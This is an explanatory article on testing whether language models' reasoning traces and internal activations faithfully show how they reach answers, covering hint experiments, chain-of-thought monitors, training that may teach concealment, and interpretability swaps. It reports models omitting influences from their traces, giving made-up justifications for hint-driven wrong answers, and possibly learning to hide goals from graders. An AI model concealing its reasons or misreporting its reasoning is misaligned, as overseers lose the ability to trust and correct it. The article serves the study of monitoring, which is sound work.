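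Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether models mention the hints they use in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Some hints were worded as answers the model had gained unauthorized access to. Claude mentioned using these hints 41% of the time, and R1 did so 19% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out a hint the model had used were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting hints to save space.

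Anthropic then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping that if the model relied more on its chain of thought, the chain of thought would include more of what influenced its answers. Faithfulness at first rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20%. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and they learned to do so in more than 99% of cases. In most of the test scenarios, their written reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Often it gave a made-up justification for the wrong answer instead.

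These results concern two models from early 2025 and multiple-choice questions that the models could mostly answer without written reasoning. Even so, they show that an outsider can't rule out an influence just because the trace doesn't mention it. For process claims, the obvious worry is that the model recalled the answer. If a model rarely mentions a note in the question, it may also not mention that it has seen the puzzle before.

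But a trace can omit something and still be true in what it includes. A model may work through a question, find two options about equally good, and use the hint to choose between them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that such omissions explain part of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests.

### A larger study with a different denominator

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, again with hints that pointed to wrong answers. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 57% for Qwen3-235B, although Qwen had only 57 trials in the main experiment.

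The 20.7% and Anthropic's 25% measure different things. Mehta counted every trial that contained a hint, including those in which the model ignored it. In one example, a tag gave "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and didn't mention the tag. That trial lowers the 20.7% even though Claude hadn't hidden any influence on its answer.

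In Mehta's main experiment, models followed the hint in 1,281 of 5,788 trials and acknowledged it in 899 of those, or 70%. That figure overstates how often models acknowledge hints unprompted, because Mehta told them to report any hints in about a third of the trials.

The scoring was also rough. A program searched the responses for words such as "hint", "notice" and "believes", and nobody checked a sample by hand. OpenAI doesn't release raw traces, so the figure for GPT-5.2 covers only the text that customers can see.

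When Mehta told models to look for hints and report them, they did so in 85 to 100% of trials, depending on the experiment. But they also reported a hint in 68% of trials that had none. The instruction lowered accuracy from 44% to 28% and made models more likely to follow the hints. A customer therefore can't fix an unfaithful trace by asking for disclosure in the prompt.

Mehta asked models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and 99.4% of the replies in the unprompted condition were yes. Mehta takes this as evidence that the models chose not to report the hint. This evidence is weak, because a model that reports non-existent hints when told to look for them may well say yes to a leading question.

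### Cutting and altering the trace

Researchers can also test whether the text affects the answer by interfering with it. In the coin puzzle, a tester could stop the model after 500 of its 2,588 tokens and make it answer at once. If that answer matches its original one, the remaining 2,088 tokens didn't determine it.

| Change to the trace | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
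| Cut it short | The missing steps weren't needed | The model needed the missing steps, or at least the computation that came with them |
| Put an error in one step | The model ignored the step or silently redid it | The later reasoning relied on the step |
| Reword it with the same meaning | The exact wording didn't matter | The wording may have carried hidden information |
| Replace it with filler | The words didn't matter, though the extra computation might have | The model probably used what the words said |

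The cutting test comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which cut each trace after every sentence and recorded the model's answer at that point. The paper warns against reading too much into how early the answer settles, because a trace may describe the model's reasons accurately even when the answer settles early, and may describe them wrongly even when it settles late.

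Recent studies find that models often settle on an answer early. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) made a forecasting model answer questions without any reasoning. On 67% of them, it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning. The written reasoning mainly made the model more confident in an answer it already favoured. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. They found that models often settle on it in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

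Models reach their answers earlier when the question is easier. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), models had often reached their answers to easier questions from the start, but a second model reading the trace couldn't predict the answer until much later. On harder questions, when models were made to answer partway through the trace, their answers gradually improved as the trace went on, which suggests that they needed the text.

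Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered reasoning steps instead of removing them. In solutions where a model had reached the correct answer in at least three steps, they changed one step, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7 or by ruling out the correct option. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The results for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, were as follows.

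| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu had changed numbers only in the mathematics problems, so the type of change might have explained the pattern. To check, they made verbal changes to school mathematics problems, and the error rate was still only 6.5%. When they changed numbers in the harder arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, the rate was 64.5%. Difficulty therefore mattered far more than the type of change.

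Some of the wrong answers on hard problems are probably ordinary mistakes, since Gemma gets 42% of those problems wrong anyway. But words found only in the altered step appeared more often in the continuations that ended in wrong answers, so the model was at least partly building on the false step.

The low error rate on school mathematics is harder to interpret. Jia and Mu conclude that the written chain didn't determine the answer when Gemma recovered from the error. But the original question was still in the prompt, and Gemma could easily have redone a simple sum without commenting on it. A person who relies on written working may also silently correct a wrong figure. The result shows that Gemma didn't depend on that particular line, but it doesn't show that Gemma would have managed without any written working.

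Publishing traces would not be enough to let outsiders run these tests, because the tester has to give the model an edited trace and make it continue. Anyone can do that with a downloadable model, but not with Claude's encrypted reasoning, which customers have to send back unchanged. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds that most tests evaluate a whole response rather than what each step contributes. A tester would have to repeat the procedure for each step to find the hard step in a solution and check that the model really took it.

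### When the model can't do without the text

The strongest objection to the hint experiments is that the hints were too easy. A model can process "the answer is (A)" in one forward pass, so it can use the hint without writing about it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Tomek Korbak and 40 others from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, sets out the argument behind this reply. It separates two reasons why a model might write down its reasoning. The model may need to, because the task takes more consecutive steps than one forward pass allows, or it may only tend to, in which case training or circumstances could change the habit. Hint tests don't distinguish between the two. If a model needs to write down its reasoning, some of the information it uses must appear in the text. According to the paper, people should be able to read that text by default,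 because models learn to use words largely as people do.

The paper's supporters sometimes claim more than it does. It acknowledges that a trace may contain only part of the relevant reasoning, and that a model could use words with meanings nobody else can decode. Its argument also applies to fewer tasks as models do more within a forward pass, as GPT-6 Astra does.

METR tested the argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* in August 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which made guessing impractical, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

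METR wrote 131 kinds of clue, from plain statements of the answer to puzzles the model had to solve. One was a fake record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured how much probability each model gave to the correct reading of a clue when the model wrote no reasoning first. If that probability was 1% or less, METR counted the clue as requiring written reasoning.

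Among 21,272 traces in which the model needed to write out steps to use the clue, METR found only three in which it plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three might have been labelling errors.

That result depends on a looser definition of faithfulness than Anthropic's. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace would be faithful by METR's definition because it includes the whole calculation, but unfaithful by Anthropic's because the model lied about where the numbers came from. Models were not reliably faithful by the stricter definition, even with complex clues. The looser definition is more relevant to an outsider checking how a model solved a problem, because the outsider needs to know which steps the model took.

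METR also tested whether a reader could tell if a model had solved a problem or used a clue. It showed OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the cases in which the model had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it had solved the problem itself. Models often failed to mention the simplest clues, but o3 did almost as well on those cases, presumably because an answer to a very hard problem looks odd when no real solution comes before it.

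Those rates would still produce many false alarms if clues were rare. Among 10,000 answers of which 100 relied on a clue, o3 would catch about 99 and wrongly flag about 376, so only about one flag in five would be right. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The clues were in the prompt, but a model could also recall both a solution and its complete derivation from training, and METR's test doesn't show that a reader would spot that.

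### OpenAI's three kinds of test

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses 13 evaluations of three kinds to measure what a reader can learn from a trace, without requiring the trace to be a full account.

Intervention tests resemble the hint experiment. The researchers change something in the model's situation, and a second model, the monitor, has to search the trace and find evidence of why the behaviour changed. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict something the researchers can check separately, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

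Process tests come closest to checking how a model reached its answer. OpenAI chose problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a small number of theorems. Experts listed the possible routes, and the monitor had to identify which steps the model had taken. This works only if a model must follow one of the listed routes to get the right answer. The problems must also be new, because a model that remembered the answer may not have followed any of the routes.

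OpenAI scores the monitors using g-mean², which multiplies the share of positive cases that a monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears, so a monitor that flagged everything would score zero. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96.

In nearly every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, but it used more computation. Monitors also did better when OpenAI asked the model follow-up questions and let the monitors read the reasoning behind its replies, which helped more than the replies alone.

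The results varied by subject. Monitors did very badly on Scruples, which tests whether they can tell when a model is trying to please the user. Outsiders can repeat only some of this work because OpenAI did not publicly release the tests that use private or restricted data.

### Influences that don't appear in necessary reasoning

METR's results largely resolve the doubts raised by the hint findings for steps that a model can't take without writing. They don't show that a trace will reveal everything that affected those steps. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that models hardly ever reported some influences, even when they couldn't have reached the answer without writing.

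In their hardest case, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and had the model write 1,000 or more traces with the fact and as many without it. They then calculated

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

where p₁ is the chance of a correct diagnosis with the fact in the prompt and p₀ is the chance without it. If the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, R is 20%, so the patient's sex affected at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. It may have affected more, because it could also have influenced diagnoses that the model would have got right anyway.

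The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. In those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses on average, and a note about a thyroid medicine influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason. It often listed all the patient's details at the start of the trace, but the researchers counted a detail only if the model used it in its reasoning.

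A model might have worked out the diagnosis in writing and then adjusted it for the patient's sex in a single forward pass at the end. To check, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without a fact, such as the patient's sex, and added the fact only when the model settled on its answer. Adding the patient's sex this late produced about 7% of the full effect, and adding the medicine produced about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have come earlier, while the model was writing the reasoning it needed.

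The written reasoning here contributed to the answer but left out part of the reason for it. A fact can influence many small choices in a trace, such as which condition the model considers first, without needing its own step. METR's harder clues took several steps to use, which is probably why the models wrote those steps out. Bürger and colleagues likewise expect traces to become reliable when a factor takes up enough consecutive forward passes. They tested only four open models, the largest with 31 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

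If a model can't solve a new and difficult problem without writing out its reasoning, the written reasoning is good evidence of the main steps it took, but poor evidence that nothing else affected the answer.

### What summaries leave out

Customers of the leading companies see at most a summary of the trace. A summary can be unfaithful to the trace in the same ways that a trace can be unfaithful to the computation. If a model mentions an influence in 25% of its traces, and the summary keeps half of those mentions (an invented figure), the customer learns of the influence 12.5% of the time.

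Measurements are scarce because outsiders normally can't compare a summary with the hidden reasoning trace it summarizes. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered some of Claude's hidden traces and found that they were about five times as long as the summaries. In 9 of 18 traces on AIME problems, the model stated the answer before deriving it.

A summary of a reasoning trace can be short as long as it keeps the details that help to distinguish reasoning from recall, such as an answer that comes before its derivation, an abandoned attempt or a remark that the problem looks familiar. These details can make an explanation less clear, so a summarizer meant to produce a clear one may cut them all. The summary will then look more like methodical problem-solving than the trace did.

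Even the original text may need interpreting. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI published parts of its agents' reasoning in a report on misbehaviour, it added "plain-language interpretations", presumably because readers would have found the originals hard to follow. They propose that developers score legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Google DeepMind already reports a measure of this kind. A high score would show that people can read the trace, but not that it is faithful.

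### How training can shape a trace

OpenAI's research found in 2025 that rewarding a model for what it writes in its reasoning trace can teach it to hide things. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally given such rewards.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI accidentally let some graders see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. These graders were other models that scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI discovered the mistake when it built a system to detect such errors and ran it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing the chain of thought in 8% of training episodes.

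OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small because letting the graders see the trace had no measurable effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed about the same over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on monitorability, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. It also described a case that OpenAI's checks could miss. The model might mention a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader might mark it down only in those. Since 1.5% of all attempts were affected, this would happen in 15 of every million attempts (Redwood's own figure is ten times too high). The graders' average scores would barely change, but over a very large training run the model might learn to stop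 mentioning such goals. Redwood thought there was about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

A grader's slight preference for orderly mathematics could go unnoticed in the same way, because a test of whether monitors can detect cheating might not show its effect. A company can also alter traces without grading them. Redwood notes that training on the outputs of earlier models can pass on their habits, and that rewards for polished answers can affect how a model writes its reasoning.

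Models may also learn to shape their traces on request. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its chain of thought only 0.3% of the time in traces of 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-6 Astra is much better at this than its predecessors. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic found only a slight increase in this ability in Claude Mythos 5.1, and that Google DeepMind found none in Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for length. A model with this ability doesn't necessarily use it to mislead, but it could more easily produce a convincing false trace.

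Training can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports gains across several settings, including for models whose monitorability had declined, but leaves open how well those gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an improvement on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to another. So if a company trains a model to mention hints, a high score on a hint test becomes weaker evidence that the model reports other influences.

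An outsider would therefore need to know what the company rewarded in training to judge a trace. Davies and Bearman ask developers to run a range of faithfulness tests before and after the later stages of training, which would show whether those stages had made the traces less faithful. As of mid-October 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published a comprehensive set of such tests.

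## Looking for the steps inside the network

When a model works out an intermediate result without writing it down, the only record of that step is in its activations. Someone with the weights can read those activations and change them while the model runs. They can therefore test whether the model identified Texas as a step between Dallas and "Austin" or went there directly.

White-box evidence of decomposition has to meet three conditions. First, the activations must represent the intermediate result, which is Texas in this example. Second, that representation must appear before the answer, because a network might also represent Texas as a by-product of reaching Austin. Third, replacing the representation must change the answer as the claimed method predicts. Replacing Texas with California should make the model answer "Sacramento". A change to some other answer would be much weaker evidence,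 since almost any damage to a network can alter its output.

### Why finding the information is not enough

Researchers usually check the first condition with a probe, a small program trained to read one kind of information from activations. To build a probe for US states, a researcher runs the model on many sentences about known states, records the activations at one layer, and fits a formula that predicts the state from those activations. If the probe then outputs "Texas" on the question about Dallas, the activations contain enough information to identify Texas.

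Probes have practical uses. In *Reasoning Theater*, stopping the written reasoning once a probe could read the final answer saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. But a probe can't show that the network uses what the probe finds. The word "Dallas" is in the prompt, so a probe might learn which city is in which state and take the step it was supposed to detect in the network.

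Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed*, found a clear case of information that a network holds at one token but doesn't use there. The open model Qwen2.5-7B had to complete sentences such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". At the last token of the prompt, a probe could identify the country 92 to 100% of the time from layer 12 onwards. Yet replacing the activations that represented the country at that token, or even all the activations there, had no effect on the answer. At an earlier token, where the model did use the country, replacing its representation produced the predicted capital 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part of the activations.

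A probe's failure to find a step is also weak evidence that the step is absent. Merin wrote sets of prompts that were identical except for one digit and looked for traces of that digit at the end of the prompt. In Ouro-1.4B, a small looped model, comparing prompts within a set identified the digit 92 to 97% of the time. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, identified it only 15 to 23% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. A company therefore can't show that its model does no hidden arithmetic by reporting that a probe found none.

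### Swapping one intermediate result for another

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses an intermediate result. The examiner asks the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and confirms that it answers "Austin". The examiner then asks the same question about Oakland, confirms the answer "Sacramento", and records the activations that represent California. Finally, the examiner runs the Dallas question again, replaces the activations that represent Texas with the ones recorded from the Oakland question, and lets the rest of the network run.

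If the network reaches its answer through Texas, it should now answer "Sacramento". If it goes straight from Dallas to Austin, it should still answer "Austin", because the prompt still mentions Dallas. An answer such as "Paris" or a string of nonsense would suggest the swap just broke something.

One success could be luck, so the examiner repeats the test on many pairs of questions and calculates

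success rate = pairs with the predicted new answer / pairs tested.

The success rate is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer. It should include only pairs where the model answers both questions correctly and the two answers differ.

That figure needs two comparisons. Swapping a random part of the activations shows how often the predicted answer turns up anyway, and swapping all the activations at the same point shows the most any swap there could achieve. In Merin's test on Qwen, the full swap succeeded in 85% of pairs, so the 79-point gain from swapping the country alone was close to the maximum.

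Swapping too much can make the test worthless. If the activations recorded from the Oakland question already contain "Sacramento", copying them will produce "Sacramento" whatever method the model uses. The examiner has to intervene after the network has identified the state but before it has found the capital.

A low success rate is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second representation of Texas that the examiner missed, or the examiner may have replaced the wrong activations.

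### What Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran a version of this test on the Dallas question. They built a replacement model, an approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku made of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on relatively few inputs, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer. In the Dallas graph, the features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with the features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

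The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by changing the same features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku's answer changed to other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features hardly changed, but Haiku's answer was no longer a capital. They then suppressed the Texas features and turned on the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, which changed Haiku's answer to "Sacramento".

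This is good evidence that Haiku took the step through Texas. But the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that operated alongside it, so internal steps and recall can both contribute to the same answer. The swap shows that the route through Texas could determine the result, but not how much the shortcut contributed to the original "Austin".

The work on addition shows that asking a model for its method can be misleading. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two methods at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

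Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. A company would be right to claim that Haiku breaks addition into parts, but Haiku's own explanation would give the wrong parts.

The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The Dallas result therefore shows that Haiku can reason this way, but not how often it does. An examiner using the method might also fail to explain about three quarters of the answers, which would be no reason to think that the model recalled them.

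Several things can go wrong even when a graph looks convincing:

- The replacement model doesn't reproduce Haiku's activations exactly. The researchers fill the gap with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
- The method takes attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, as given. It can't explain why the network drew on one word and not another.
- The researchers remove weaker connections and group related features by hand, so the simplified graph depends partly on their judgement.
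- The replacement model may reach the same result as Haiku through a chain of influences that doesn't exist in Haiku.

Some of the checks can't detect the last problem, because the way the researchers hold activations fixed guarantees that some effects will match the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in Haiku's answer, such as the swap from Austin to Sacramento.

### Success rates in larger models

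*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) applies swaps to newer models and reports how often they work. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is disposed to output at a given point in its computation, even if it never outputs them.

The lens measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the activations at the last layer. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

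J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h stands for the activations at the chosen layer and h_final for those at the last layer. Multiplying h by J gives an estimate of what those activations will contribute to the output. The network's own final step then converts the result into a score for each token.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At the middle layers, the lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

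On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With so few questions, 70% has a 95% interval of roughly 56 to 81%, so Haiku's lower score may be due to chance.

The swap could have worked because the representation of "ant" already included some of the answer "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two swaps took effect. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model was using the animal before it had worked out the number of legs.

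Another experiment shows that only a small part of what a probe reads may matter. For 90 questions, the researchers built a conventional representation of each intermediate result by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. They split this representation into the part that the lens could read, which held roughly 10 to 15% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the readable part produced the predicted answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The latter figure fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the new concept from spreading into the readable part.

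The lens can also follow several steps. Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with 49. In the later layers, 21 rose to the top of the list first, then 42, then 49. Separate experiments that replaced activations confirmed that these were the layers that mattered for each step.

The researchers also compared written and unwritten reasoning by suppressing the ten strongest lens concepts at each token. At its strongest, this suppression reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but it barely affected tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. On school mathematics, suppression lowered Sonnet's accuracy much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. This suggests that Sonnet can do the same work internally or in writing, and depends less on internal steps when it has written ones.

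The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, and it doesn't show how those concepts relate. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. Swaps of number words often failed, which is a serious limitation for checking claims about mathematics. The lens also misses some computations. Sonnet broke lines of text at about the right length without any numbers appearing in the lens, although numbers did appear when the researchers asked Sonnet how long a line was.

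### Translating activations into text

A list of words is a crude description of a reasoning step, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the model under study. One copy receives the activations from a single token and writes a description. The other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure by

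variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The reconstructions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they did not capture 20% to 40% of the variation.

The descriptions helped in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This hypothesis led the researchers to faulty training examples that confirmed it, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in Russian.

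Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model used. Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This redirected the rhyme about half the time.

But the descriptions often contain false statements. One named a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but never mentioned that chronicle. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that further training doesn't reduce the rate of such errors. Statements that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, but the researchers could show this only for statements about the input text. They had no comparable way to check statements about the model's reasoning,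 which are the ones that matter for a process claim.

Another risk is that the program writing the description is a capable language model. If the activations reveal the question, the program could solve the problem itself and describe steps that the original model never took. A fluent derivation in the description would then be no better as evidence than one in an unfaithful reasoning trace.

Tests of a related method suggest that this concern is realistic. An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers insert the activations into the oracle's prompt in place of marker tokens. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* compared an oracle with a language model that saw only the corresponding text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the oracle scored 0.38 at predicting the next token in a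 chain of thought, and the text-only model scored 0.30. At recovering the previous token, they scored 0.45 and 0.20. The oracle apparently got some information from the activations, but the text-only model achieved most of the oracle's score on next-token prediction without them.

The same researchers asked the oracle about politically sensitive facts that Chinese models conceal. It answered more readily when they gave it no activations. The oracle was built from one of these models, Qwen, and already contained the facts.

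Fine-tuned oracles can also miss particular concepts that are present in the activations, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found. An examiner checking how a model solved a problem can best use an oracle's descriptions to suggest an intermediate result, then test that result with a swap.

### Looped models need different tests

A test that works on an ordinary network can give a false negative on a looped one. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied Anthropic's lens and eleven kinds of intervention to two open looped models, with an ordinary 64-layer model for comparison. They could read and change intermediate concepts in both looped models, but the two models kept those concepts in different ways.

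| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48, all run four times | 8, of which the middle four run 16 times |
| Layers each token passes through | 192 | 68 |
| What happens to an intermediate result | The network rebuilds it in every loop | The network carries it forward from loop to loop |
| Where an intervention works | It must cover all the remaining loops | It acts only within about two loops |

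One test prompt was "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". Ouro represented Italy in successive loops, but the lens could not follow the concept from one loop to the next. Ouro's developers trained it so that the end of every loop could serve as an output. Each loop therefore converts its results into a form close to words, and the next loop encodes them again. An examiner who replaced Italy in only one loop might see no effect, because the next loop would tend to restore it. The examiner could wrongly conclude that Ouro doesn't use Italy to find the currency.

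In 98% of tests, Wang and Reid could redirect a concept that Huginn had worked out itself. But when they inserted a new concept and asked the model to report it, it failed all 97 times, although Ouro could do this. They also cite an earlier study that used simpler lenses and found little evidence of a readable chain of thought in Huginn. Findings about looped models evidently depend a good deal on the tools researchers use.

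Some other designs reason without text by feeding the last layer's activations back in as the next input, in place of a written token. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reviews the evidence that these activations carry steps like those of a written chain. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adapts the swap to such models. The researchers replace the activations at one step and have the model recompute every later step, so that the change can take full effect. Because each step has a definite beginning and end, it is easier to choose where to intervene than in a loop within a forward pass.

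A looped model's scores can also mislead readers about what its loops do. Merin found that Ouro-1.4B, when it had to answer immediately, solved 6.5% of school mathematics problems after one loop and 23% after four. Almost all of the gain came with the second loop, which also improved Ouro's scores on tests without arithmetic. The gain therefore doesn't show that each loop takes another step towards the solution.

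Merin then looked for an intermediate result in problems that combine two numbers and subtract a third. The activations contained a faint trace of the first result. Replacing it changed the answer as predicted in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. Merin required a gain of at least 10 percentage points to conclude that a model uses a value, and a gain reliably below two points to conclude that it doesn't. The gain here met neither threshold, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the first result.

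### When several descriptions fit the same data

Ouro's faint trace also illustrates a general objection to white-box evidence, that different mechanisms can produce the same activations. Suppose the problem is a + b − c. Adding c back to the answer gives a + b. Activations that hold the answer and a copy of c can therefore look like activations that hold the intermediate result a + b, even if the network found the answer in some other way. Merin could not tell these two possibilities apart.

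But rival descriptions usually lead to different predictions somewhere. To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 from the earlier example, a network might add first, getting 21, then 42, then 49, or it might multiply first, getting 8 and 34, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 44 should change the answer to 51 in both cases, so that swap can't distinguish between them. Replacing 21 with 22 should also give 51 if the network adds first, but it should do nothing if the network multiplies first, because that method never uses 21.

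Using the same swap on several questions can rule out other rival explanations. Anthropic's researchers replaced the model's representation of France with that of China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. If the swap worked by inserting an answer, the representation of China would have to contain all of those answers. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It failed mostly where the original concept had been weak in the lens.

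No set of experiments can rule out every alternative description of a calculation, but checking a process claim rarely requires that. If the two remaining descriptions are "adds first" and "multiplies first", the model solved the problem by decomposition either way. Failing to rule out an alternative is much more serious when that alternative has no intermediate step, as with Ouro. The evidence is then compatible with the company's claim but doesn't support it.

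### What open weights let outsiders check

Anyone can download Ouro or Huginn, repeat these experiments and dispute the conclusions. They can also check basic facts about a model's design. In a September 2026 article on looped transformers, Sebastian Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice and keeps separate cache entries for each pass. Its developers tried sharing the entries between passes, which halved the cache but made the model worse.

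Published code can also correct a description of a model. Ouro's design includes a mechanism for taking the output from an earlier loop. But Raschka points out that the released software runs every loop before choosing which output to use, so an early exit saves no computation, though a reader of the design alone would probably have assumed it did.

If the developer also publishes the training data, outsiders can look for the sources of an answer. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) gives a method for estimating which training examples influenced a looped model's output, and in which loop. This might help separate recall from computation, since a strong influence from a near-copy of the question would point to recall.

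Results from open models don't transfer directly to closed ones. Ouro and Huginn both loop their layers, yet they need different interventions, partly because their developers trained them differently. Outsiders can't know whether Astra resembles either of them. Ouro and Huginn are also tiny compared with leading commercial models, at 2.6 and 3.5 billion weights. Researchers can use an open model to show that a mechanism is possible and to develop a test, but someone then has to run that test on the closed model. Results from a company's older models don't transfer directly to its newer ones either. For example, Anthropic's graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't establish how Claude Fable 5.2 gets from Dallas to Austin.

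The question about Belgrade's airport would make a good test for Astra. The inventor is Nikola Tesla, whose five-letter surname leads to element 5, boron. If Astra takes those steps, replacing its representation of Tesla with one of Edison should change the answer to carbon, element 6. In the longer versions, an examiner could also replace Belgrade with another city. If Astra had only guessed the airport, it would still answer "boron" after that change.

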